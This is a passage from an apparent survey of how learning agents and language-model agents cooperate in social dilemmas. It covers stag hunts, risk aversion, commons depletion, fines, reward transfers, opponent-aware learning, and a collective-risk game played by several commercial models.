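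Suppose 100 members with θ = 0 all hunt hare. About 70 would have to switch to stag by mistake before stag became the better choice. If they all hunt stag, only about 30 would have to switch by mistake before hare became the better choice. As mistakes become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time in the state that takes more mistakes to leave, which here is everyone hunting hare.

The population settles on stag in the long run when the threshold falls below 50%. In Ganguly and colleagues' stag hunt, this happens when θ is below about −0.18, so a mild taste for risk is enough. If agents are less likely to make mistakes that lose them more payoff, θ must be below about −0.27. These results describe very long periods. Dozens of members would have to err at about the same time to move the population from one equilibrium to the other, so it could stay where it started for longer than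 any simulation runs.

Risk attitudes make no difference to the long-run outcome if the better equilibrium is also the safer one. In one of Mohammadi and colleagues' examples, cooperating yields 4 with a cooperator and 1 with a defector, while defecting yields 0 with a cooperator and 2 with a defector. Mutual cooperation yields more than mutual defection, and a cooperator's worst result (1) is better than a defector's (0). Cooperation therefore survives whatever the population's attitude to risk. A designer who can change the payoffs may find it more dependable to compensate cooperators whose partners defect than to try to make agents less cautious.

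### Withstanding a faulty partner

Gonzales and colleagues tested strategic caution in a stag hunt on a 9 × 9 grid, where two agents collect resources and then meet to receive their payoffs. Each agent gets 4 if both hunt stag, 2 if it hunts hare, and 0 if it hunts stag alone. The most cautious agents learned to hunt hare, with a combined return of about 20 per game, while the least cautious learned to hunt stag and earned about 60. Agents that ignored risk also learned to hunt stag, with returns between those two figures.

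With these payoffs, the threshold for an agent that cares only about its average payoff is exactly 50%, so neither outcome is risk-dominant, and a little caution could determine which one the agents reach.

Gonzales and colleagues then made the partner faulty by having it take a fixed action, such as moving in one direction, with some probability at each step. The cautious agents kept most of their return at every level of noise, while the stag hunters' return dropped sharply. However, the stag hunters started with a much higher return, and would have to lose two thirds of it before they did worse than the cautious agents did with a working partner.

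Caution was more useful in Overcooked, a game where two agents cook and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. Risk-averse agents did about as well as the others with their usual partner. When the partner was faulty 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their return, while those with little or no risk aversion kept less than 40%. The game offered no safe option with a low return, so risk aversion made agents cooperate in a way that depended less on their partner's habits.

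The paper's risk parameter is easy to misread because higher values mean more caution in the theory but less caution in the experiments. The results fit the second interpretation, since agents with low values hunted hare while those that ignored risk hunted stag.

### When learning makes partners unreliable

Ganguly and colleagues study how agents that already cooperate can stop cooperating. Even a well-meaning partner sometimes hunts hare because it is still exploring. If it hunts stag 80% of the time, hunting stag earns 1 more on average than hunting hare, but each stag hunt yields either 5 or −5. As that rate falls towards 70%, the average advantage shrinks to zero, but the payoffs still vary widely. A run of bad luck can then push one agent towards hare, which makes it a worse partner for the other. Below 70%, hare earns more on average, so both have reason to keep moving towards it.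 Ganguly and colleagues call this the "Optimist's Hangover", because optimistic learners find cooperation easily but can lose it again.

Making the agents cautious about their rewards only raises the threshold. The proposed remedy instead makes an agent learn less from its stag hunts when its partner is unpredictable. The agent keeps a running estimate p of how often the partner hunts stag, and multiplies each update after a stag hunt by

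1 / (1 + βp(1 − p))

At β = 1, the factor is 0.86 for a partner that hunts stag 80% of the time. It is lowest, at 0.8, for a partner that hunts stag half the time. Updates after hare hunts stay the same. In the full version, β increases when rewards fall.

Ganguly and colleagues' figures for how far this lowers the threshold do not agree. Their formula subtracts βp*(1 − p*)/10 from the original threshold p* = 0.7, which gives 0.679 at β = 1. Their table of predictions gives 0.58. The condition behind the formula shows that the answer also depends on b, the average recent reward against which the agent judges each new result. Solving that condition gives a threshold of

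0.7 − (b − 2) βp(1 − p)/10

with p set to the threshold itself. The formula's 0.679 is about right if b is 3. Even if b is 5, the highest reward in the game, the threshold is 0.63, so 0.58 is impossible at β = 1.

The remedy leaves the threshold unchanged if recent rewards have averaged 2, but raises it to 0.74 if they have averaged 0. It can therefore help a pair that has been cooperating to keep cooperating through a short run of low rewards, but it makes cooperation harder to restart once rewards have stayed low.

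In the main test, agents trained for 3,000 episodes with an opponent that chose its strategy at random. With β = 1, they settled on hunting stag, doing so more than 92% of the time even when the opponent's behaviour was very noisy. Ordinary PPO agents hunted stag about 63% of the time in the basic test. With β = −1, which makes agents learn more from stag hunts with an unpredictable partner, the agents came to hunt hare.

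This opponent did not learn, so the test leaves out the mutual learning that the theory is about. The opponent's strategy also came from a distribution that, as described, favours neither action. If so, it hunted stag only half the time on average, and the agents would have received higher payoffs by hunting hare. The test shows that the remedy can keep an agent cooperating, but not that the agent benefits from cooperating.

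In another experiment, risk-averse agents ended up cooperating only about half the time when their partner's behaviour was 40% noise. This fits the claim that caution about rewards undermines cooperation. But agents that ignored risk still cooperated more than 90% of the time, although the theory presents them as fragile. The paper calls β = 1 risk-averse in this experiment and risk-seeking in the main one, so readers can't compare the two experiments by their β values.

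### Optimism and leniency

Other researchers have tried to make agents tolerate their partners' mistakes. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to three methods from the 2000s. A distributed Q-learner never lowers its estimates, so it keeps trying an action that has succeeded once. A lenient learner ignores low rewards early in training and ignores fewer of them later. A hysteretic Q-learner uses a smaller learning rate when lowering its estimates than when raising them.

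The effect of hysteretic learning on the stag hunt is easy to calculate. Suppose the learning rates are small and the rate for bad news is k times the rate for good news. The agent's estimate for hunting stag then settles above 2 if the partner hunts stag with a probability above

7k / (3 + 7k)

This gives the usual 70% when k = 1, but 54% when k = 0.5 and only 19% when k = 0.1.

Zhang and colleagues use a risk-seeking entropic objective to give a similar kind of optimism a mathematical basis. The agent evaluates its situation as if everyone might act somewhat better than they do now, with a penalty if this imagined behaviour differs too much from their present behaviour. In a small test world, two agents could earn the most by meeting at one position, but they lost 10 if one of them was slightly off. Ordinary learners mostly settled on a safer position with a lower reward, while optimistic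 learners found the best one. The gain was small when the task was to balance a ball on a shared table. The best optimistic setting scored 169.2, compared with 167.9 for hysteretic learning and 167.1 for ordinary Q-learning.

In both tests all agents received the same reward, so none could gain from another's optimism. A hysteretic learner with k = 0.1 would keep hunting stag with a partner that joined it only 30% of the time, and its average reward would be −2, when it could get 2 by hunting hares.

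Optimism can also make a learner underestimate a rare disaster. In the previous section's example, a risky action loses 100 with probability 1%, and a safe one always loses 0.5. A hysteretic learner with k = 0.1 and small learning rates estimates the risky action's average loss at about 0.1 instead of 1, so it chooses the risky action. The learner should give less weight to bad results caused by its partners but not to those caused by disasters, and it can't tell them apart if it sees only its own rewards.

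### When contributing is the safe choice

When one contribution is enough, strategic caution has the opposite effect and favours contributing. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each get 1 if at least one of them contributes, and contributing lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.4. An agent that contributes gets 0.6 whatever its partner does. An agent that doesn't contribute gets 1 if its partner does and 0 otherwise, so relying on the partner is the riskier choice.

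An agent that cares only about its average outcome (θ = 0) should refuse to contribute if its partner is more than 60% likely to contribute. With the entropic objective, this threshold rises to 71% at θ = 1 and 96% at θ = 5. In the equilibrium where both agents randomize, each contributes with a probability equal to the threshold, so the chance that neither contributes falls from 16% at θ = 0 to about 0.2% at θ = 5.

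The game also has equilibria in which one agent does most of the work. Qu and colleagues prove that enough caution removes such free-riding from a broad class of two-player games, provided agents choose with some randomness. The randomness is needed because a free-rider that is certain what its partner will do faces no risk to be cautious about.

Qu and colleagues' training method gives each agent an adversary that imitates its partners but tries to lower the agent's reward. They tested it in a simplified kitchen where moving reduces reward. In all 30 runs with ordinary training, one agent learned to stand still while the other did the work. With the adversary, both agents worked and the team received more reward. The method also helped simulated warehouse robots, trained in groups of four, to work in groups of up to ten. When pairs of language models were trained with it to debate mathematics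 problems, they agreed on the right answer more often.

A few very cautious members may be enough to protect a large group. In *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, Guha models a group that needs only one volunteer, where a fraction of the members plan for the worst case. The chance that someone volunteers may fall at first as the group grows, but it reaches 100% in larger groups. Standard theory predicts that without such members this chance keeps falling.

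Strategic caution means planning for partners that contribute less than expected. It favours contributing if the partners' shortfall would make the agent's own contribution more valuable, and refusing if the shortfall would make that contribution useless. Either can happen when a target requires some but not all members to contribute.

The next table again covers the groups of six in which three must contribute, at a cost of 10 each, to prevent a 50% risk of losing 100. It assumes that everyone in the population is equally cautious about the disaster and about each other, and gradually moves towards the action they value more.

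| θ | Share that must contribute at the start | Share contributing in the end | Groups that then miss the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 63% | 14% |
| 0.01 | 20% | 71% | 6% |
| 0.03 | 25% | 82% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 97% | almost none |

When contributing is common, caution makes it more reliable, because members worry that their group will fall one contributor short. When contributors are rare, strong caution discourages members from making a contribution that probably won't be enough. Everyone refusing to contribute remains an equilibrium at every level of caution in the table. *Collective Dangerous Behavior* (Bochet, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues, 2013) similarly finds that cautious and dangerous equilibria can coexist in a bargaining game with uncertainty, whatever the players' attitudes to risk.

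Whether more caution helps therefore depends on the starting point. If 40% of the population contribute at first, raising θ from 0 to 0.03 cuts the share of groups that eventually miss the target from 14% to 1%. But raising θ to 0.1 leads everyone to stop contributing, and every group misses the target.

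## Deep learning agents and methods for raising cooperation

Deep learning agents often see a simulated world as a grid of pixels and can only move, turn or fire a beam. They have no built-in action for cooperating, so they have to learn how to cooperate while also learning whether it brings more reward.

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) define a sequential social dilemma using a payoff table built from trained agents. They train some agents under conditions that produce cooperative behaviour and others under conditions that produce selfish behaviour. They pair the agents in every combination and average the rewards to estimate the payoffs R, S, T and P. The environment is a sequential social dilemma if R is above both P and S, 2R is above T + S, and agents have a reason to defect out of greed (T > R), fear (P > S)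 or both.

"Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas" studies pairs of deep Q-networks trained in two games. In Gathering, agents collect apples and can temporarily remove each other from the game with a beam. Using the beam brings no reward in itself, but the agents learned to use it often when apples were scarce. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and a wolf gets a larger reward if the other is nearby at the capture. Larger bonuses for joint captures led to more joint hunting.

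The Gathering and Wolfpack worlds both yielded payoff tables of the prisoner's dilemma type. Larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering, where aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and less in Wolfpack, where hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. In both worlds, the larger network made the harder behaviour more common, which could not be predicted from a payoff table.

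More patient agents, those with a higher discount factor, defected more in both worlds. In Gathering, this is probably because removing a rival only benefits the attacker later, when it has the apples to itself. Patience favours whichever behaviour has the delayed benefit, so it favoured cooperation in Barfuss's collapse model, where the harm from defecting came later.

### How learners emptied a common pool

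In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) placed twelve deep Q-learners in a world where apples regrow faster when more apples are nearby. A bare spot with more than four apples within two squares has a 10% chance per step of growing a new one. With one or two apples nearby the chance is 1%, and with none it is zero. An area that the agents strip completely stays bare until the world resets at the end of the 1,000-step episode.

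For about the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered and collected apples as they came across them. The apple supply stayed healthy, and the total harvest was close to its eventual peak. The agents then became good enough at finding and picking apples to destroy the supply. At the worst point, the apples ran out about halfway through each episode, and the agents collected less than half as much as they had when acting at random.

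The harvest began to recover after about 1,500 episodes. The agents had learned that when apples were scarce, it benefited them to hit a rival with a beam that removed it from the game for 25 steps. They gradually began to do this when apples were more plentiful too. With fewer agents harvesting at any moment, the apples had time to regrow, and the harvest slightly exceeded its original level. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents kept depleting the apples.

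The agents never learned to limit their harvesting. An agent alone on a small map did learn to harvest sustainably, because it got the full benefit of its restraint. In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents had the beam. It drove the others out of a territory and kept the apples there healthy, while the others harvested all the apples on the rest of the map. Walls that made territories easier to defend increased inequality.

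The agents went through about 600 episodes of collapse before the recovery began, and they could do so only because every episode started with a full pool.

### Changing what agents value

A designer can instead change the rewards so that agents care about more than their own harvest. Peysakhovich and Lerer found that prosocial agents, which also count their partner's reward, solve stag hunts better than selfish ones. To see why, suppose airline 1 in the two-airline example adds a fraction w of airline 2's payoff to its own. If airline 2 skips screening, airline 1 loses 15 by screening but saves 180 for airline 2, so it should screen if w is above one twelfth. It should also screen if airline 2 screens. Airline 2 then does best to screen too, even if it is entirely selfish.

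One caring agent is not enough for mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier game, where each contribution costs 10 and cuts both agents' expected losses by 8, an agent with w above one quarter will contribute. A selfish partner will still refuse, and averages −42 while the caring agent averages −52.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, made agents dislike unequal rewards. With N agents, agent i's reward r_i becomes

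r_i − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

where the sums run over the other agents j. The α term lowers the agent's reward when others have more (envy), and the β term lowers it when the agent has more than others (guilt). Because agents collect rewards at different times, the comparison uses running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

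Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five in two worlds where agents could fine each other. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. Harvest is similar to Perolat and colleagues' world. Ordinary learners did badly in both. Guilt raised cooperation in Cleanup without the need for fines, but only if enough agents had it. In Harvest, a single envious agent improved the outcome considerably because it fined the others when they took too much.

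Envy can do harm when agents have no way to punish. With α = 5 and no guilt, each airline would need to be over 99% sure that the other will screen before it screens too, up from 75%, because it would fall far behind if it screened alone. Guilt alone, at β = 0.05, lowers the threshold to about 50%. If both airlines skip screening, they lose the same amount and neither envy nor guilt applies, so joint skipping remains an equilibrium in both cases.

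### Fines

Agents that have to learn when to fine each other often fail to learn it, because fining lowers the punisher's own reward while benefiting everyone. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) makes fining automatic. Each agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would reduce its own reward most. It then fines those actions, with larger fines for more harmful ones.

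In one public goods game, five agents can each contribute 1. The total is tripled and shared equally, so an agent gets back 0.6 of its own contribution and loses 0.4. If the other four each fine a refuser δ, the refuser loses 4δ, so contributing is better when δ is above 0.1. In simulations, everyone contributed when δ was at least 0.3, even if each fine cost the punisher 1.4. At δ = 0.2, everyone contributed only if each fine cost the punisher 0.4 or less.

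Tang and colleagues also tested the method in a world with lasting damage. Twelve agents forage for berries worth 3 points each. Some agents can also take forbidden berries worth 4, but doing so permanently reduces the value of the ordinary berries to 1. With automatic fines, these agents left the forbidden berries alone and the group collected about 439 points, compared with about 61 when an untrained network decided whom to fine. D3C, a method in which agents learn to mix their own rewards with those of others, did worse here than ordinary selfish learners, though it had done well in several of the other games.

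To save costs, an agent fines a partner less often if past fines have not reduced that partner's defections, so a determined defector can escape the fines by ignoring them for long enough. It is also unclear whether selfish agents would adopt this automatic rule.

### Transfers between agents

In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) had agents exchange the difference between their rewards. An agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported figure, and both agents adjust their rewards by that difference. If one of two players keeps defecting while the other cooperates, the exchange swaps their payoffs, so the defector gets S and the cooperator T. If only one airline screened, it would then get −100 and the other −295, and each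 airline would do best to screen whatever the other did.

An earlier method, MATE, has agents exchange tokens of a fixed value x. In the prisoner's dilemma, x must be at least P − S and at least (T − R)/3. With the payoffs Altmann and colleagues use (0, −1, −2 and −3), a value of 1 is enough. If all payoffs are multiplied by ten, the agents need tokens worth 10, although the dilemma has not changed.

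When the size of the rewards changed during training, cooperation among agents using fixed tokens deteriorated in nearly every test. Agents that exchanged differences kept cooperating, with occasional brief dips when the rewards shrank almost to zero. The tests included a version of Harvest with twelve agents, where fixed tokens did slightly better if reward sizes stayed constant.

The exchange works only if agents report honestly. One honest neighbour is enough to penalise a defector, and the penalty does not shrink in larger groups, because it depends on the neighbour that has lost the most. But an agent that sends false replies can penalise a cooperator, and if no agents take part, they revert to ordinary selfish learning.

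### Rewards learned for resilience to shocks

A reward that makes a group withstand shocks is hard to write by hand. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) inferred one from examples. They simulated 500 runs in which two agents moved at random around a small apple orchard, and removed some of the apples halfway through each run. They scored each run by how well the group held up compared with an undisturbed run, using consumption, remaining apples, equality and the time agents went without food. They then fitted a reward function that gives higher totals to runs with higher scores.

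On its own, this reward could make agents so cautious that they preserved the apples but ate few of them. The version that worked best also rewarded each agent for its own eating. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tested it over 5,000 steps with a loss of apples, a period of slow regrowth and a period in which one agent moved at random. The agents took the last apple in 13.2% of 500 runs, far less often than agents trained only on their own consumption.

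A later experiment used a larger orchard with four agents and three trees, where a tree disappears permanently once agents have picked all its apples.

| Training | Runs in which agents took the last apple | Average apples eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward plus own consumption | 6 of 50 | 22.9 |
| Own consumption only | 25 of 50 | 16.7 |
| None (random movement) | 50 of 50 | 14.5 |

The agents ate more and preserved the supply for longer. A 12% chance of collapse per run is still high if a collapse is final, since the chance of at least one collapse in ten runs is 72%. The method also requires a full view of the world and knowledge of when each shock begins. The best reward function relied on features that the researchers chose by hand, such as how many apples surround each agent.

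### Anticipating how others learn

The remedies described so far change the rewards or add payments. Learning-aware agents keep their selfish rewards but account for how their behaviour changes what others learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, the best-known of these methods.

An ordinary learner improves its expected reward on the assumption that its partner stays as it is. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take one learning step, and improves the reward it expects after that step. If x is agent 1's strategy, y is agent 2's, and V₁ and V₂ are their expected rewards, agent 1 changes x in proportion to

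∂V₁/∂x + η (∂V₁/∂y) (∂²V₂/∂x∂y)

The first term is the ordinary one. In the second, ∂V₁/∂y is how much agent 1 gains as agent 2's strategy y increases, and ∂²V₂/∂x∂y is how a change in x affects the direction in which agent 2 learns. The number η is the assumed size of agent 2's learning step.

The earlier two-agent disaster games, with a contribution cost of 10 and an initial expected loss of 50, show the effect of this extra term when agents play without memory. The agents contribute with probabilities x and y.

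| Rule for preventing the disaster | Ordinary term | LOLA's extra term |
|---|---|---|
| Both must contribute | 50y − 10 | 2,500ηx |
| One contribution is enough | 40 − 50y | −2,500η(1 − x) |
| Each contribution cuts the risk by 8 points | −2 | 0 |

When both agents must contribute, LOLA's extra term favours contributing, because an agent that contributes encourages its partner to do the same. At η = 0.01, two equally cooperative agents learn to contribute if they start above 13%, compared with 20% for ordinary learners. When each contribution cuts the risk by a fixed amount, LOLA makes no difference, because an agent's choice doesn't affect what its partner should learn.

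When one contribution is enough, LOLA discourages contributing, because an agent that contributes less gives its partner more reason to learn to contribute. If η is above 0.016 and neither of two LOLA agents contributes, both will keep refusing, each acting as if the other were about to start contributing. Ordinary learners would leave this state, since a contribution of 10 saves the contributor 50.

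*COLA* (2022) traces such "arrogant" behaviour to LOLA's assumption that its partner is an ordinary learner. This assumption is false when two LOLA agents meet, so each tries to steer the other without accounting for the other's attempts to steer it.

LOLA is more useful in repeated games, where strategies can respond to earlier moves. In Foerster and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learners ended by defecting, with an average reward of about −2 per round, while pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat and cooperated. The basic method requires access to the partner's parameters, but a later version in the same paper estimates them from the partner's behaviour.

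### From inference to extortion to cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that avoids LOLA's second derivatives and involves searching a long history of play for signs of a partner's learning. The paper also proposes an explanation, starting with extortion, of why learning-aware agents cooperate.

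Suppose a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2, so that R = 1, S = −1, T = 2 and P = 0. An extortionist cooperates 75% of the time after its partner has cooperated and never after its partner has defected. A partner that always cooperates gets 0.5 per round on average, and one that always defects gets 0, so a partner that learns will come to cooperate. The extortionist then gets 1.25 per round on average, more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation.

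If two extortionists meet, their cooperation soon dies out, because neither starts cooperating again after a defection. But each could do better by cooperating more. Each extra act of cooperation lowers an agent's payoff by 1 but makes its partner 75 percentage points more likely to cooperate in return, which raises the agent's expected payoff by 1.5. As both agents learn this, they become more cooperative.

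*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, February 2026) showed that agents can go through these steps without any built-in assumption about how their partners learn. The agents are neural networks that process the whole history of a 100-round game with the payoffs above. Each agent plays half of its training games against another learning agent and half against a fixed player that responds to the previous round according to randomly chosen probabilities. The agent isn't told which kind of partner it has. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under each of two learning algorithms.

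Weis and colleagues then trained agents in separate stages to find out why.

1. *Inference.* Agents that trained only against the random fixed players learned to work out what kind of partner they had and switch to the best reply, all within a single game.
2. *Extortion.* The researchers froze one of these adaptable agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, using its tendency to adapt to make it cooperate on unfavourable terms.
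3. *Mutual shaping.* Two agents that had learned extortion then trained against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within a game, and further training made this more cooperative behaviour permanent.

Agents ended up defecting if they trained only against another learner instead of a variety of partners, or if they knew from the start who their partner was. An agent that already knows its partner doesn't need to adapt during the game, so its partner can't influence it by changing how it plays.

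The last stage was less reliable with one of the two algorithms, a standard method called A2C. Some pairs of A2C extortionists cooperated at first but later went back to defecting. The designers still had to supply the varied pool. Weis and colleagues suggest that large models trained on diverse data could learn to cooperate in the same way, but they tested only small networks in the prisoner's dilemma.

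### Selfish learners in a large population

A result from October 2026 suggests that agents may be able to cooperate without foresight and without identifying their partners. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated 2,500 agents that all play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with each other. Each agent's strategy consists of two probabilities: p, of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and q, of cooperating after the partner defected. After each set of games, every agent adjusts its strategy slightly in the direction that most improves its own average payoff.

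Suppose cooperating costs c and gives the partner b. If the partner cooperates with probability p after cooperation and q after defection, an extra act of cooperation returns b(p − q) on average. An agent therefore gains by cooperating more only if its partner's p − q is above c/b, which is one half in the main simulations. When strategies start out random, only one partner in eight meets this condition, so cooperation falls at first.

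When all agents had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended up always defecting. When their rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, the population settled on a generous form of tit-for-tat that almost always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. This happened because the slow learners that started out returning cooperation were still doing so after the fast learners had turned to defection, which gave the others a reason to cooperate again. As in the airlines' stag hunt, slow learners acted as if they were committed to their strategy.

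Wolfe and Plotkin also changed the strategies of random groups of agents after the population had learned to cooperate. Populations with varied learning rates became fully reciprocal again in all 500 trials, while those with equal rates did so in none of another 500.

Small random errors in learning also led populations with equal rates to cooperate, but an isolated pair of noisy learners still learned to defect. Barfuss and Meylahn's noisy pairs did learn to cooperate, perhaps because they could use win-stay, lose-shift. That strategy depends on a player's own last move, which Wolfe and Plotkin's agents ignore.

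Both 2026 results rely on diversity. Weis and colleagues' agents need partners with varied strategies to learn to adapt, while Wolfe and Plotkin's groups need some members that adapt slowly. Varied learning rates also work less dependably in small groups. With ten agents, the outcome often depended on chance, while with 1,000 it was almost certain, whether success or failure.

### If the disaster can happen only once

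None of these experiments includes a catastrophe that permanently ends learning. The agents in the next table finish training and then face a shared disaster once.

| Remedy | Can work in a one-off game | Can work if agents have never experienced the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | yes | no |
| Guilt | yes | yes |
| Envy | no, fines must have time to change behaviour | yes |
| Automatic fines | yes, if agents expect them | no |
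| Exchange of reward differences | yes, if agents expect it | yes |
| Rewards learned from shocks | yes | only with simulated shocks |
| Learning-aware agents and tit-for-tat | rarely | no |

Guilt, envy and the exchange of reward differences can work even if agents have never experienced the disaster, because they respond to refusers having more than contributors, which agents see immediately. The other remedies depend on agents having learned how refusing to contribute affects themselves or others.

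The drawback is that comparing rewards does not show whether a contribution is worth making. Suppose each contribution takes 10 from the contributor's reward and adds only 4 to the reward of each of the two agents. They get −50 each if neither contributes and −52 each if both do. If only one contributes, it gets −56 and the other gets −46. Swapping these two rewards makes contributing the better choice whatever the other agent does. The exchange would therefore lead both agents to contribute, leaving each with −52 instead of −50.

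For Wolfe and Plotkin's agents, a 5% chance that the game will end after each round would weaken reciprocity only slightly, raising the p − q they need from a partner from 0.5 to 0.526. The greater danger comes while agents are learning. Every population in the simulations went through a period in which agents forgave only about one defection in 1,000. Even if two such agents each return 90% of the other's cooperation, they cooperate in only about 1% of rounds. The population with varied learning rates took thousands of learning steps to get past this stage, and a disaster caused by widespread defection could easily have happened before then.

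In a two-player game, tit-for-tat punishes only the defector, but in a larger group it can also punish players who cooperated. Suppose six players must all contribute to prevent a disaster and one refuses. If another player stops contributing in response, the group is two contributions short instead of one, which also hurts the four who still contribute. Fines can target the refuser without making the disaster more likely.

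### Disagreement over how to cooperate

Stastny and colleagues (2021) argue in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that many situations have several cooperative outcomes, and that agents may disagree on which to choose. The standard prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, has one obvious cooperative outcome.

Unequal wealth is enough to cause this problem in a collective-risk dilemma. Suppose one agent has 60 and another has 30, and they must contribute 36 between them to avoid a 90% risk of losing everything they have left. They could divide the 36 in at least three ways that someone might call fair.

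| Rule | Richer agent gives | Poorer agent gives | What they keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | 18 | 18 | 42 and 12 |
| Equal shares of wealth | 24 | 12 | 36 and 18 |
| Equal wealth afterwards | 33 | 3 | 27 and 27 |

All three rules are equilibria, since neither agent could gain by giving less if the other kept to the rule. But if the richer agent follows the first rule and the poorer one follows the second, they give 18 and 12 and fall 6 short. They then keep only 4.2 and 1.8 on average, although each has given its fair share under the rule it follows.

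Several of the remedies could make such a disagreement worse. Each agent, judging by its own rule, sees the other as giving 6 too little. If both respond to defection with fines, they will fine each other, and if both respond by giving less, they will move further from the target. An agent with strong enough guilt and envy terms would favour the third rule, but a richer agent without those terms has no reason to accept it. Agents that train together may settle on one rule, but agents that trained in separate groups could follow different rules when they first play each other.

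## Language-model agents facing a shared disaster

Language models from different companies are trained separately, so they too may bring different rules to a shared task. In most experiments, a model can read the earlier moves and react to them, much as the small networks in the previous section worked out what kind of partner they had, but its weights stay fixed, so it starts the next game with the same habits. An experiment from November 2026 instead used reinforcement learning to train copies of a model as a team, and measured how their play in several social dilemmas changed during training.

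### Contributions that barely change with the risk

Huynh and colleagues had five fixed models play 3,950 games of the ten-round collective-risk dilemma. In this game, six players each have 40 units, can give at most 4 per round, and must together reach a target of 120. The models came from five companies and were of a kind people might deploy in large numbers. In every round, each agent received the rules and everyone's past contributions, then replied with its next contribution.

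In 550 of the games, all six players were copies of the same model, and the risk ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The table gives the average total that each agent contributed at four of these risk levels. The last two columns cover all eleven levels.

| Model | No risk | 10% | 50% | 90% | Games that reached the target | Expected payoff lost, compared with the best possible |
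|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.2 | 98% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 100% | 80% |
| *Best for the group* | 0 | 0 | 0 or 20 | 20 | | |

Four of the models gave roughly an equal share of the target at every positive risk. This works well when the risk is above 50%, because the group is then better off reaching the target. At a 10% risk, however, a Gemini agent gave 20 and kept 20, although it would have kept 36 on average if nobody in the group had given anything. The students who played by the same rules in 2008 did respond to the level of risk.

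Grok's groups succeeded as often as Gemini's, but they reached the target around the seventh round and continued contributing, so Grok's agents kept only 5 units on average, compared with 20 for Gemini's. Qwen's agents stopped contributing too soon. They gave 2 units in nearly every round through the ninth, which usually brought the fund to 108, but 95% of them gave nothing in the last round. At a risk of 90%, a Qwen agent's expected payoff was about 2.2 units, less than the 4 it would have been if nobody had contributed.

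### Two tests in which contributing cannot pay

Giving an equal share at low risk isn't necessarily a mistake. An agent that valued money by its logarithm, as Merhej and colleagues' learners did, would prefer a guaranteed 20 to any gamble with even a small chance of leaving it with nothing. Huynh and colleagues calculate that at a risk of 10%, somewhat weaker risk aversion would be enough to justify an equal share. They therefore looked at two situations in which neither risk aversion nor concern for the group could justify contributing.

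In a game without any risk, the players keep their money whether or not they reach the target. Four of the five models still contributed about as much as usual. GPT-5.6 Luna gave nothing, so it distinguished no risk from some risk, but it gave the same amount at a 10% risk as at a 90% risk.

In the second situation, the outcome is already settled because the fund has reached 120 or no longer can. To create this situation, Huynh and colleagues placed one model among five scripted partners that always gave 0, always gave 2 or always gave 4. A fourth script copied the group's average, which in practice meant always giving 2. When its partners always give 0 or always give 4, the model can't change the outcome and does best to give nothing. When they always give 2, it does best to give nothing if the risk is below 50% and exactly 20 if the risk is above 50%.

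| Model | Partners give 0: total | of which after the outcome was settled | Partners give 2: total | Partners give 4: total | of which after the outcome was settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 0.1 | 21.1 | 15.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 0.2 | 20.0 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 12.1 | 18.1 | 20.4 | 8.1 |
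| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 11.1 | 29.9 | 32.9 | 16.2 |

Contributions in the early rounds are hard to judge, since the models didn't know their partners were following a script and might have been trying to encourage them to give. That explanation no longer applies once the outcome is settled. After six rounds with partners that gave nothing, a Qwen agent had typically given about 18 units. Even if all six players had given the maximum in each of the last four rounds, the fund would have reached only 114 units, short of the target, but Qwen still gave about 12 more.

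The prompt didn't show the running total, so arithmetic errors could explain some of this waste. But the history contained enough information to calculate the total, and Claude, Gemini and GPT almost always stopped in time.

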